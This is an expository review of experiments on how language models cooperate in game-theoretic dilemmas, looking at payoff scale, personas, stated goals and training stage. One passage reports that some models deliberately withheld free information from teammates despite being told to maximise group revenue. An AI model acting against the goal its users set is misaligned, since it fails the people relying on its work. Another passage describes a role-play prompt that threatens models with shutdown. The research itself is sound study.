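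| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 68% | 19.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 41% | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 87% | 63.6 | 25.6 |

All five models' cooperation rates varied with the scale of the payoffs. When Han and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among the games at random, at most 0.2% of shuffles for each model produced a range of rates as large as the real one. GPT and Grok cooperated more when the penalties were larger, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. At a multiplier of 0.25, Gemini's rate was at its highest, 87%, and Claude's was at its lowest.

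The effect of payoff scale also depended on the language. Grok's cooperation rate in English rose from 14% at a scale of 0.01 to almost 100% at a scale of 10. As the scale increased from 0.01 to 0.5, Claude's rate fell from 65% to 33% in French but rose from 35% to 48% in Arabic.

A fixed-size motive such as guilt should make cooperation fall as the payoffs grow. Qwen's cooperation fell, but GPT's and Grok's rose, so such a motive doesn't explain the overall pattern. People sometimes respond to stakes, but mostly when the sums are large. Much of the change in the models' cooperation came at multipliers of 1 or below, where Han and colleagues think no human participant would notice a meaningful difference.

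### Personas that work backwards

In some conditions, players cooperated more often when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. The next table shows the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" players minus that of the "selfish" players, in percentage points, so the numbers for these conditions are negative.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
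| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −21 | −23 | +21 | +18 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −17 | −10 | +2 | −5 | +10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −34 | −58 | +12 | +24 | +23 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −90 | −92 | −81 | −70 | −57 |
| Grok 4.20 | −45 | −43 | −26 | −32 | −23 |

Claude and Gemini cooperated less when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish, but only at multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1, the two at which no penalty is above 1. Qwen and Grok showed this reversal at every multiplier. Averaged over all ten multipliers, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish.

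One possible explanation is that the models sometimes treat the penalties as rewards, which swaps the roles of the two options. A player who wants the highest number does better by choosing the option that counts as cooperation, whatever its partner does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the partner defects, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner cooperates. Yet both players would get more if both defected (6 each) than if both cooperated (2 each). The misread game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which is the standard table doubled. A selfish player who misreads the table in this way appears to cooperate, and a cooperative player appears to defect.

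An earlier experiment from the same research group offers some support for this. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, report that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the multiplier was 0.1. The mistake is easy to make, and the paper itself mixes up rewards and penalties. It lists the payoffs as T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which is correct only if the numbers are rewards, and then analyses them as penalties.

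Han and colleagues suggest a different reason for the reversals in Qwen and Grok: the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" could mean loyal to one's partner in crime or helpful to the interrogators. This could explain why a persona has the opposite of its intended effect at every multiplier. It is less convincing for Claude and Gemini, where the persona's effect changed direction with the multiplier even though the story stayed the same. Han and colleagues checked that the recorded penalties matched the table but did not test whether the models understood it. If a model misread the table, its recorded cooperation rate doesn't measure its willingness to cooperate.

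### What else could explain the effect

The Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. This contradiction makes it hard to compare languages, but it can't be the only reason for the reversed personas. If the persona worked completely backwards in Arabic and Chinese and had no effect in the other three languages, the average difference would be −40 points. Qwen's was −57 or lower at every multiplier, and Gemini's reached −58. The contradiction also doesn't explain why scale mattered, since the wording stayed the same across multipliers and Grok's cooperation changed greatly in English alone.

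The story may also give the models a reason to respond to scale. An earlier version of the paper describes the penalties as years in prison, which would make the worst outcome about five weeks with a multiplier of 0.01 and 10,000 years with a multiplier of 1,000. A prisoner has little reason to care whether a sentence is 200 years or 1,000, so someone who took the story seriously might not treat the game with the largest penalties as a scaled-up version of the one with the smallest.

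Every player had a persona, so the experiment doesn't measure what the models do without one. Claude's overall cooperation rate of about 42% is an average over players told to be cooperative and players told to be selfish, so it is not Claude's default rate. A persona could also make a model more sensitive to scale, since the persona's wording stays the same while the payoffs change.

Gemini seems to respond to the size of the numbers more than to the way they are written, at least in one comparison by Han and colleagues. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point. Keeping three decimal places and raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost 10 points. Han and colleagues did not try other formats, such as words or scientific notation, or run this test on the other models.

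Han and colleagues conclude that a cooperation rate is specific to a combination of model, language, persona and payoff scale, and that researchers should routinely report how sensitive their results are to scale. The possible causes they suggest are the fixed text of the prompt, the way models represent numbers, differences in how companies train their models to follow instructions, and a distorted version of the human response to stakes that models learned from text. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. They don't conclude that small payoffs reverse a model's underlying preferences.

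### Whole-number payoffs

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They asked each model to maximise its points and told it how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%.

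Under the original payoffs, GPT always defected. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma defected when the similarity was low and cooperated when it was high. Claude cooperated most often, 70% of the time, when the similarity was 80%.

Some models treated the similarity figure as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose a player expects both to defect, for 1 point each, and considers cooperating instead. If the other player has a chance b of making the same switch, cooperating earns 2b points on average, which is more than defecting earns when b is above 50%. Rescaling the payoffs does not change this threshold. Kundu and colleagues' results broadly fit this calculation.

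Their payoffs were whole numbers at every scale, so the fairest comparison is with Han and colleagues' results for multipliers of 1 and above. The ranges across those multipliers are much smaller. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a range of about 4 or 5 points across six multipliers. Claude's range of 5.1 and Qwen's of 2.8 are therefore weak evidence of any effect, but GPT, Gemini and Grok still vary by more than chance would explain.

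Kundu and colleagues could easily have missed effects as small as those in Han and colleagues' experiment, where no model's cooperation rate changed by more than 7 percentage points between multipliers of 1 and 10. Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples for each condition, so each of their cooperation rates has a standard error of up to 17 points. In addition, some models always defected at low similarity whatever the scale, so those conditions were unlikely to reveal a small effect.

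The two studies therefore agree fairly well if we ignore fractional payoffs, except on Grok. In English, Grok cooperated in practically every round at multipliers of 10 and 1,000 but in only 72% of rounds at 100. Its rate fell in the other four languages too. Grok's behaviour shows that models can be sensitive to scale even when the payoffs aren't fractions. Kundu and colleagues did not include Grok in their scaling test or multiply the payoffs by 100, so their results don't contradict this.

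The two studies also differed in how much the models could reason before choosing. Kundu and colleagues asked theirs to think through the problem in writing first. In Han and colleagues' experiment, one model produced about 80,000 tokens (fragments of words) over 40,000 decisions, or about two per decision, which is enough to name an option but not to compare expected penalties. Written reasoning might make models less sensitive to scale, but neither study compared scale effects with and without it.

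### Earlier experiments

Polachek and colleagues had already tested whether language models respond to stakes as people do. They repeated Yamagishi's student experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt contained three one-shot games with stakes of 100, 200 and 400 yen, so the model saw all the stakes together, as the students had. The prompts also included the payoff table, because in preliminary trials the models had failed to work out the payoffs from the rules.

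The students had cooperated less for larger sums, but none of the models showed this pattern overall. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected at every stake, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100. For every model except DeepSeek-R1, the order of the games affected cooperation more than the stakes did. GPT-3.5 cooperated 75% to 85% of the time in the first game and 20% to 30% in the third, whichever stakes came first. A researcher who always presented the stakes in increasing order would have seen cooperation fall as the stakes rose, and could have mistaken this for the students' response to larger sums.

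In later experiments, the direction of the effect depended on the model. Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large with multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 10, in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, and Mistral defected more when they were large. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) reports similar variety among ten models. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Only one model steadily lowered its offers as the sum grew.

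The earlier version of Han and colleagues' paper extended the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral to five languages. It concluded that models become more cooperative as the stakes rise, and attributed this to alignment training and human-like reasoning. Testing only three multipliers can easily suggest such a trend. In the newer data, four of the five models cooperate least at 0.1 when only 0.1, 1 and 10 are compared, but across all ten multipliers the trend is clear only in GPT and Grok. Gemini, for example, cooperates more at 0.01 than at 1, 10 or 1,000.

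### What averages hide

Averaging over models can make the effect of scale look much smaller than it is. When one model cooperates more as the payoffs grow and another cooperates less, the changes partly cancel out. The average cooperation rate of the four models other than Grok varies by only 6 points across the ten multipliers, although each model's own rate varies by at least 8. Running more games would make the average more precise but would not fix this problem.

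An average trend may also not hold for every language model. Han and colleagues classified each player by which of four standard strategies its moves most resembled. Across all the language models, the share of players classified as "always defect" fell from 44% at the smallest multiplier to 28% at the largest, whereas their evolutionary model predicted a rise to nearly 100%. But the fall came from GPT and Grok. In Claude, Gemini and Qwen, the share was slightly higher at the largest multiplier than at the smallest.

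Averaging over personas can also hide changes. When the multiplier rose from 0.1 to 0.25, Claude's average cooperation rate changed only from 38% to 37%, but the rate rose from 26% to 47% among players told they were cooperative and fell from 50% to 27% among those told they were selfish.

A rescaling check is cheap to add to an evaluation. Han and colleagues spent between about $4 and $67 on the 2,000 games for each of these five models. The check also needs no human data, because theory gives the expected result for a player who wants only points. If a model's cooperation rate changes with the scale, an evaluator should not report the rate from a single table as a general measure of how cooperative the model is. The change may also be a sign that the model has misunderstood the table, and asking it a few direct questions about the payoffs could help confirm this.

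A model can pass the check without using the payoffs. A program that always cooperates has the same cooperation rate at every scale, and so does one that always defects, as GPT-5.4 mini did in Kundu and colleagues' experiment. To find out whether a model uses the payoffs, an evaluator also has to change the ratios between them, which should affect the choices of a player who wants points.

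## Language models when the incentive to cooperate changes

Pal and colleagues used their series of donation games to test whether models cooperate less when cooperation costs more. The payoff for mutual cooperation is always 10, and the cost of cooperating, x, rises from 0 to 10. At each cost, the models again named their move for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, rather than playing the game out. They answered each question fifty times, with a single letter and no explanation. The answers show how a model would treat a defector, even if it never meets one when it plays a copy of itself.

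### When cooperation becomes more expensive

The table gives the share of cooperative answers in two of the five situations.

| Model | Situation | x = 0 | x = 3 | x = 6 | x = 8 | x = 9 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | First round | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | After both defected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First round | 100% | 100% | 62% | 48% | 10% | 28% |
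| | After both defected | 100% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | First round | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| | After both defected | 100% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | First round | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 16% |
| | After both defected | 100% | 96% | 48% | 38% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | First round | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | After both defected | 100% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 38% | 26% |

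Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical answers at every cost x from 0 to 9, cooperating unless the partner had just exploited it. After exploiting a partner, GPT-5 always went back to cooperating at x = 0 but did so only 22% of the time at x = 9. It came close to always defecting only at x = 10, where two cooperators earn no more than two defectors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose first move depended much on the cost while the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

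For the other four models, a higher cost mostly changed how they responded to a defection, which rarely happens when two copies of a model both start by cooperating. If Pal and colleagues had recorded only self-play, they would have found Claude, GPT-4o and Llama cooperating in more than 90% of rounds at every cost from 0 to 9. Gemini's response would have been easy to see, because at x = 6 two copies would both start by cooperating in 38% of games and would defect from the second round on in the rest.

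Most of these strategies stop being equilibria above x = 5, where the normalised gain g exceeds 1, because their punishments are too short. In an endless game, mutual defection has to last at least g rounds to cancel the gain from one defection, which means one round at x = 5, four at x = 8 and nine at x = 9. Claude's strategy, like win-stay-lose-shift, goes back to cooperating after one round of mutual defection. At x = 8, a partner who defects twice in a row gets 18 + 8 = 26 points, compared with 20 for two rounds of cooperation, and can then repeat this.

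By then, GPT-4o had switched to something close to grim trigger, whose punishment never ends. GPT-5's punishments also grew longer, but not by enough to keep deterring a constant defector. At x = 6, it returned to cooperation after mutual defection 48% of the time, so a constant defector would face about two rounds of punishment on average, more than the 1.5 needed to deter it. At x = 8, the average was 2.6 rounds, but four were needed.

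Forgiving less as the cost rises is sensible. Opening with cooperation at x = 9 is harder to justify, because cooperation is an equilibrium there only if the game lasts at least ten rounds on average, and the prompt mentioned only "several rounds".

### When the game becomes shorter

In a separate experiment with the standard payoffs, Pal and colleagues told the models that the interaction would end after each round with probability w. They set w at 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the average game lasts 100, 10, 5 or 2 rounds.

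Claude's answers did not change. Its forgiveness lowers its payoff when a game lasts two rounds on average. Pal and colleagues drew a million random strategies, and nearly all of them earned more against Claude's strategy than it earns against itself. Llama played grim trigger almost perfectly at all four values of w, and grim trigger is an equilibrium at each of them. But without the sentence about stopping, Llama had often forgiven defections, so it seems to have responded to the mention of an ending rather than to its probability.

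GPT-5 and Gemini did respond to the probability w. As w rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the share of answers in which GPT-5 went back to cooperating after exploiting its partner fell from 86% to 18%, although it still opened with cooperation 98% of the time. The share in which Gemini opened with cooperation fell from 98% to 20% in Pal and colleagues' raw counts, but from 98% to 46% in their table of estimated strategies.

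At w = 0.5, cooperation is only just an equilibrium under the standard payoffs, and it is not risk dominant. Four of the five models still opened with cooperation in at least 98% of their answers. In the most similar game in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, people did so 19% of the time.

Pal and colleagues also gave the models a description of a single round with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in fifty answers each, Gemini cooperated in eight of fifty, and Llama cooperated in all fifty. Claude always opened with cooperation when it could expect two rounds, so it distinguished a repeated game from a single round, but it did not distinguish long repeated games from short ones.

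Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic, so fifty identical answers mainly show that a model answers one particular prompt consistently.

### Before and after post-training

Some differences between models may come from how developers train them. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and a further stage uses people's preferences or other rewards. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models from these three stages in seven open-weight families, all small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, with 84 payoff settings in all. The prompts asked the models to seek a high long-run payoff, stated a 99% chance of another round, and showed either the last two rounds or the last forty.

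In one of the dilemmas, a public goods game, three or five players each kept or contributed one unit per round. The table shows average contribution rates with forty rounds visible, for four values of the return on a contributed unit. The last column gives the decline along a straight line fitted to the four rates.

| Training stage | Return 0.8 | Return 0.6 | Return 0.5 | Return 0.4 | Decline in points |
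|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.8% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 2.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% | 9.8 |
| Preference or reward training | 42.2% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 31.4% | 10.5 |

On average, the trained models responded more to the return than the base models did, but they contributed less and earned fewer points, since groups that contributed less also earned less. A player who wanted only points did not need to stop contributing as the return fell, because full contribution was an equilibrium at every return. Even in the least favourable setting, with three players and a return of 0.4, the grim-trigger threshold is δ = 0.75, well below the 0.99 in the prompt.

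The averages combine very different results across families. In the models with preference or reward training, the decline was 25 points for Tülu 3, 24 for Nemotron-Cascade and 15 for InternLM2, but no more than 7 for any of the other four families. The drop in the overall level comes from SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3, whose base models contributed at least 98% of the time at every return. In the remaining four families, the fully trained model contributed more on average than the base model. A base model that nearly always contributes may not be responding to the payoffs, and could, for example, be continuing the pattern of moves in its history.

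In a three-player donation game, the average cooperation rate fell from about 54% in base models to about 14% after supervised fine-tuning and 10% after the further training. Liu and colleagues found the resulting loss of points more consistent across model families than in the public goods game. Cooperation responded little to the change in payoffs, declining by only about 2 points in the fully trained models. However, Liu and colleagues changed only the benefit to the other players, not the donor's cost, so a selfish player's immediate gain from defecting stayed the same.

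### What a longer history does

Showing the models more of their history also reduced cooperation, an effect Liu and colleagues call the "memory curse". When the visible history grew from two rounds to forty, the average cooperation rate in the six two-action games fell by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after preference or reward training. Trained models cooperated less with the longer history in all seven families, and in six of them cooperation fell more than it did in the base model.

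Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. If a model cooperates less after seeing a defection, it adds another defection to the record that its partners see in later rounds. Two copies of the model can then lead each other to keep defecting, especially if neither readily starts cooperating again.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the record by comparing the trained models' choices when saved records from public goods games were shown and when they were hidden. With a 99% chance of another round, showing the record lowered contributions by 22 points in the models with preference or reward training. When the prompt described the current round as the last, showing the record lowered contributions by 12 points on average, although the effect varied widely between model families. A player who cares only about its own score should ignore the record in a last round, because keeping the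 unit scores higher whatever the others have done. Hiding the record also shortens the prompt, which might account for part of the difference.

Liu and colleagues tested separately whether the prospect of future rounds affected cooperation, using game histories they had written themselves. Averaged over the three training stages, public goods contributions were 74% when the prompt described the round as the last and 73% when another round was almost certain. In a game about sharing a limited resource, the models showed restraint 44% of the time in a last round and 59% when the game would probably continue. The models could therefore respond to the prospect of future rounds, but much more in some games than in others.

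### Contributions when there is no risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a group game in which the best strategy depends on a single probability, p. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

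If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5. Below that risk, the group earns most on average by contributing nothing, and above it by contributing exactly 120 units. At p = 0, contributions waste units and help no one, so neither caution nor concern for the other players can explain them.

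Huynh and colleagues tested five models in self-play, with ten games at each level of risk. At every positive risk, Grok 4.20 contributed much more than an equal share, while the other four (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed about 20 units each. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero. In the original human experiment with these rules, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 90%, and none did at 10%.

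The original prompt referred to a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target, but never stated the player's goal. Replacing these phrases with neutral ones changed little. Huynh and colleagues then added an opening statement that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player, out of 40 units.

| Model | No goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0.1 | Selfish goal, p = 0.9 |
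|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With a selfish goal, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk but a full share at 10% risk. Contributing a full share leaves a player with 20 units, while contributing nothing would leave 36 on average. A very cautious player might choose the certain 20, so this alone does not prove that they ignored the stakes. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. Qwen contributed somewhat more as the risk rose but never reached the target under the selfish goal, and Grok contributed more than necessary at every risk level.

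Failure to identify the strategy with the higher average payoff does not seem to explain these results, at least for three of the models. In separate calls during another set of games, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether contributing a full share or contributing nothing had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. However, the prompt in these games did not state a goal, so the models had no instruction to choose the strategy with the higher payoff. Huynh and colleagues also did not ask the question at zero risk, where the selfish goal made the largest difference.

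### Models that respond to partners more than to stakes

Huynh and colleagues also had one model play with five scripted partners, which contributed 0, 2 or 4 every round, or an amount copied from the group. Contributing nothing is the best reply to partners that always contribute 0, because one player cannot reach the target alone, and to partners that always contribute 4, because they reach it without help.

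No model consistently played the best reply. In 1,000 of these games, the models played it exactly 186 times, and each time it was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway. Some early contributions may have been reasonable, because the partners' behaviour was not known in advance. Contributions made after the outcome was certain are harder to justify. With partners who always contributed 4, Grok contributed an average of 16 more units per game after the group had reached the target, and Qwen contributed 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about one unit or none. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain part of this waste.

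In games with partners that contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for a player who always chose the best reply. Most of the models Pal and colleagues tested similarly reacted strongly to a partner's last move and only weakly to the cost of cooperating.

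A model that sticks to a fixed contribution can do well with copies of itself and badly with other models. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target. When Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the other five had contributed no more than their share.

### Defection in single rounds and ways to prevent it

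Cooperation looks much rarer in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, which tested six models in four dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a three-player public goods game. In single rounds, all six models always defected, with or without extended reasoning. Their justifications mostly included the goal of maximising their own payoff.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. Under repetition, the same players meet again, as in the iterated game. Under reputation, players get new partners every round but see how those partners behaved before, so a player who defects against one partner can lose the cooperation of the next.

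Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party, the mediator, that follows a published rule. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating gives a payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1. Otherwise, the two choices give the same payoff. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, even for a player who does not trust the other.

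A contract changes the payoffs. If both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must give that player 1.5 points, the defector's payoff (T) falls from 3 to 1.5 and the cooperator's (S) rises from 0 to 1.5. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whether the other player cooperates (2 points rather than 1.5) or defects (1.5 rather than 1).

Contracts and mediation restored the most cooperation among the more capable models. Repetition produced much less cooperation when a player's partners varied. These results fit the theory, because a suitable contract or mediator makes cooperation safe within a single round, whereas cooperation in a repeated game depends on what each player expects of the other. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which models with higher payoffs became more common, and this pressure increased cooperation under the four mechanisms.

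### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests language models in a setting that removes the selfish reason to defect found in a social dilemma. Ten copies of one model work on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. An agent can ask for missing pieces and send pieces to others as often as it likes. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy. The agents are told to maximise the group's total revenue, but each earns revenue only from the tasks it submits.

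A simple program that always asks, shares and submits completed about 204 tasks in twenty rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, OpenAI's o3 17% and GPT-4.1-mini 6%. General ability, measured by the models' ratings on a public leaderboard, barely correlated with the results, although eight models are too few to rule out a correlation.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to test whether the weaker models were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When a program answered every request, o3 completed 95% of the possible tasks, so it could request information and finish its work. It completed 15% when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both versions, completing 14% and 30% respectively, which points to a lack of competence. Yadav and colleagues also analysed the agents' private notes and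 concluded that the weak models often withheld information deliberately.

Selfish motives do not seem to fully explain the results for o3-mini. In ordinary runs, it answered 95% of requests and completed 50% of the possible tasks. When the program made the requests, o3-mini completed only 17%. A fixed tendency to withhold information is unlikely to cause such a large drop. The program asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the number of requests may have contributed to the drop.

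A small bonus for each piece of information sent improved the results of models that had failed to share. These models therefore responded to their own payoff, even though their instructions were about the group's payoff. But the prospect of more revenue cannot explain why they withheld information before the bonus, since withholding it earned them nothing.

### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to contradict each other. Some find almost universal defection, and others find cooperation that barely depends on the incentives. The models' goals and the games also differed between experiments.

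| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Own payoff | Single round | All six models defected |
| Kundu and colleagues | Own points | Single round | Eight of nine models almost always defected |
| Pal and colleagues | Reward equals own points | Single round | Three of five models never cooperated, and one always did |
| Pal and colleagues | Reward equals own total points | "Several rounds" | Four of five models nearly always opened with cooperation, up to x = 9 |
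| Huynh and colleagues | None | Ten rounds, zero risk | Four of five models contributed |
| Huynh and colleagues | Own cash payoff | Ten rounds, zero risk | Two of those four nearly stopped, and one contributed much less |
| Yadav and colleagues | Group revenue | Twenty rounds of free sharing | Groups completed 6% to 79% of possible tasks |

The number of rounds explains much of the contrast. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 defected in single-round games and cooperated in repeated ones, and both choices are reasonable for a player who wants points. The only sign that it cooperates by default in repeated games is that it kept cooperating when doing so meant giving up more points or when the game was expected to be very short.

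Defection in single rounds is also weak evidence that a model uses the payoffs. Defecting is the best choice under every Prisoner's Dilemma table, so a model that compares the payoffs behaves the same as one that has simply learned to defect in this game. An experimenter can distinguish the two by changing the conditions until cooperation becomes the better choice. When Kundu and colleagues raised the similarity figure from 0% to 100%, six of their nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating, so those six had not simply learned to defect.

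Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much the stated goal can matter. When told to maximise its points, it almost always defected in Kundu and colleagues' ordinary single-round game. In Huynh and colleagues' game, it contributed half of its money at zero risk when given no goal, and almost nothing when given a selfish goal. Without a goal, a model may treat the task as a request to do its share. If so, its contributions reflect how it interprets the prompt and may be poor evidence of how it would act when trying to maximise its payoff.

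The goal does not explain Grok 4.20's behaviour. It almost always defected in Kundu and colleagues' single-round game, but in Huynh and colleagues' longer game it contributed over 36 of its 40 units at zero risk, even when told that only its own cash mattered. Kundu and colleagues asked their models to reason in writing about a table with four outcomes. Huynh and colleagues used a version of Grok without extended reasoning, and it had to keep track of sixty contributions. Either difference could matter, but neither experiment tested them separately.

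Even the single-round results depend on the set-up. GPT-4o never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' single-round game, which used the standard payoffs and a one-letter answer. In Kundu and colleagues' version, which used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and included written reasoning, it often cooperated but also often defected.

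## What a language model treats as its payoff

A Q-learner learns from its payoffs, but a language model's weights stay the same throughout these experiments. The model receives a payoff of 5 points only as a line of text in its next prompt, so a payoff table can affect it only through how it processes that text.

The points in the table are the stated payoff. The prompt may also assign a goal, such as earning as many points as possible or beating the partner. Training has also left the model with dispositions, perhaps to be fair or to bargain hard, that affect how it responds to every prompt. Under the standard payoffs, a model's cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether it cooperates to earn points, predicting that its partner will reciprocate, or simply tends to cooperate when a prompt mentions another agent.

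### Points that nobody receives

Experimenters usually pay human participants according to their scores. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that models cannot receive such payments and might not want money if they could. They suggest that researchers either rely on a model's willingness to play a role in which points matter or train a model to value a fictitious currency. It is an open question which method gives results that hold better outside the experiment.

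Their own simulated environment uses role-play to give credits a purpose, though that purpose, like the credits, exists only in the prompt's text. The prompt describes a platform that charges each model 10 credits per round for computing power and permanently shuts down any model whose balance falls below zero. According to the prompt, a credit is worth about a dollar, and models may later spend credits on whatever goals they prefer. In one example the model starts with 9 credits, so it will be shut down in the first round unless it earns more.

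A model that gives up credits so that another model earns more may value the other's success, or it may expect a favour in return. Perrault and Wilder propose varying whether the other model will learn of the decision. If the first model cooperates less when the other won't find out, it was probably motivated partly by the expected favour. In their experiments, different models cooperated for different reasons, and changing the framing or the suggested role could greatly alter a model's behaviour.

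Researchers can also train a language model directly on payoffs. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, for example, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with rewards based on moral rules. The experiments in the last two sections involved no such training.

### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues tested how much the assigned goal matters under the standard payoffs. Their basic prompt already told each model that its final reward was the total points it earned. They then added one of nine sentences to the prompt and asked the same questions again. The table shows how often the models cooperated on the first move.

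| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 22% |
| "Think about winning." | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
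| "Play like a pro." | 100% | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of four cooperative sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cooperative sentences told the models to accumulate points without exploiting the other player, to keep that player's welfare in mind, to think about fair outcomes, or to "be a saint".

Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt moved Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o from mostly cooperating to near-total defection, even though the basic prompt already said almost exactly the same thing about the reward. The models always opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so two copies of any of them would earn 1 point per round instead of 3. Defecting makes sense if a player expects the other to defect, but the added sentence gave the models no new information about the other agent. They may have read it as a cue to be selfish,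 though the experiment can't confirm that.

If an agent's goal is to outscore the other agent rather than to maximise its own points, only the difference in points matters. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0, while defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 and being exploited is worth −5, so defection is the best choice in every round, however long the game lasts. GPT-5 always opened with cooperation when told to maximise its own points, and almost never did when told to outscore the other agent. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o opened with defection under both instructions, and Llama opened with cooperation under both.

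The phrase "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" made all five models open with cooperation again and made some of them more forgiving. Immediately after being exploited, Gemini cooperated 80% of the time and GPT-4o 52%. Neither had ever done so under the basic prompt.

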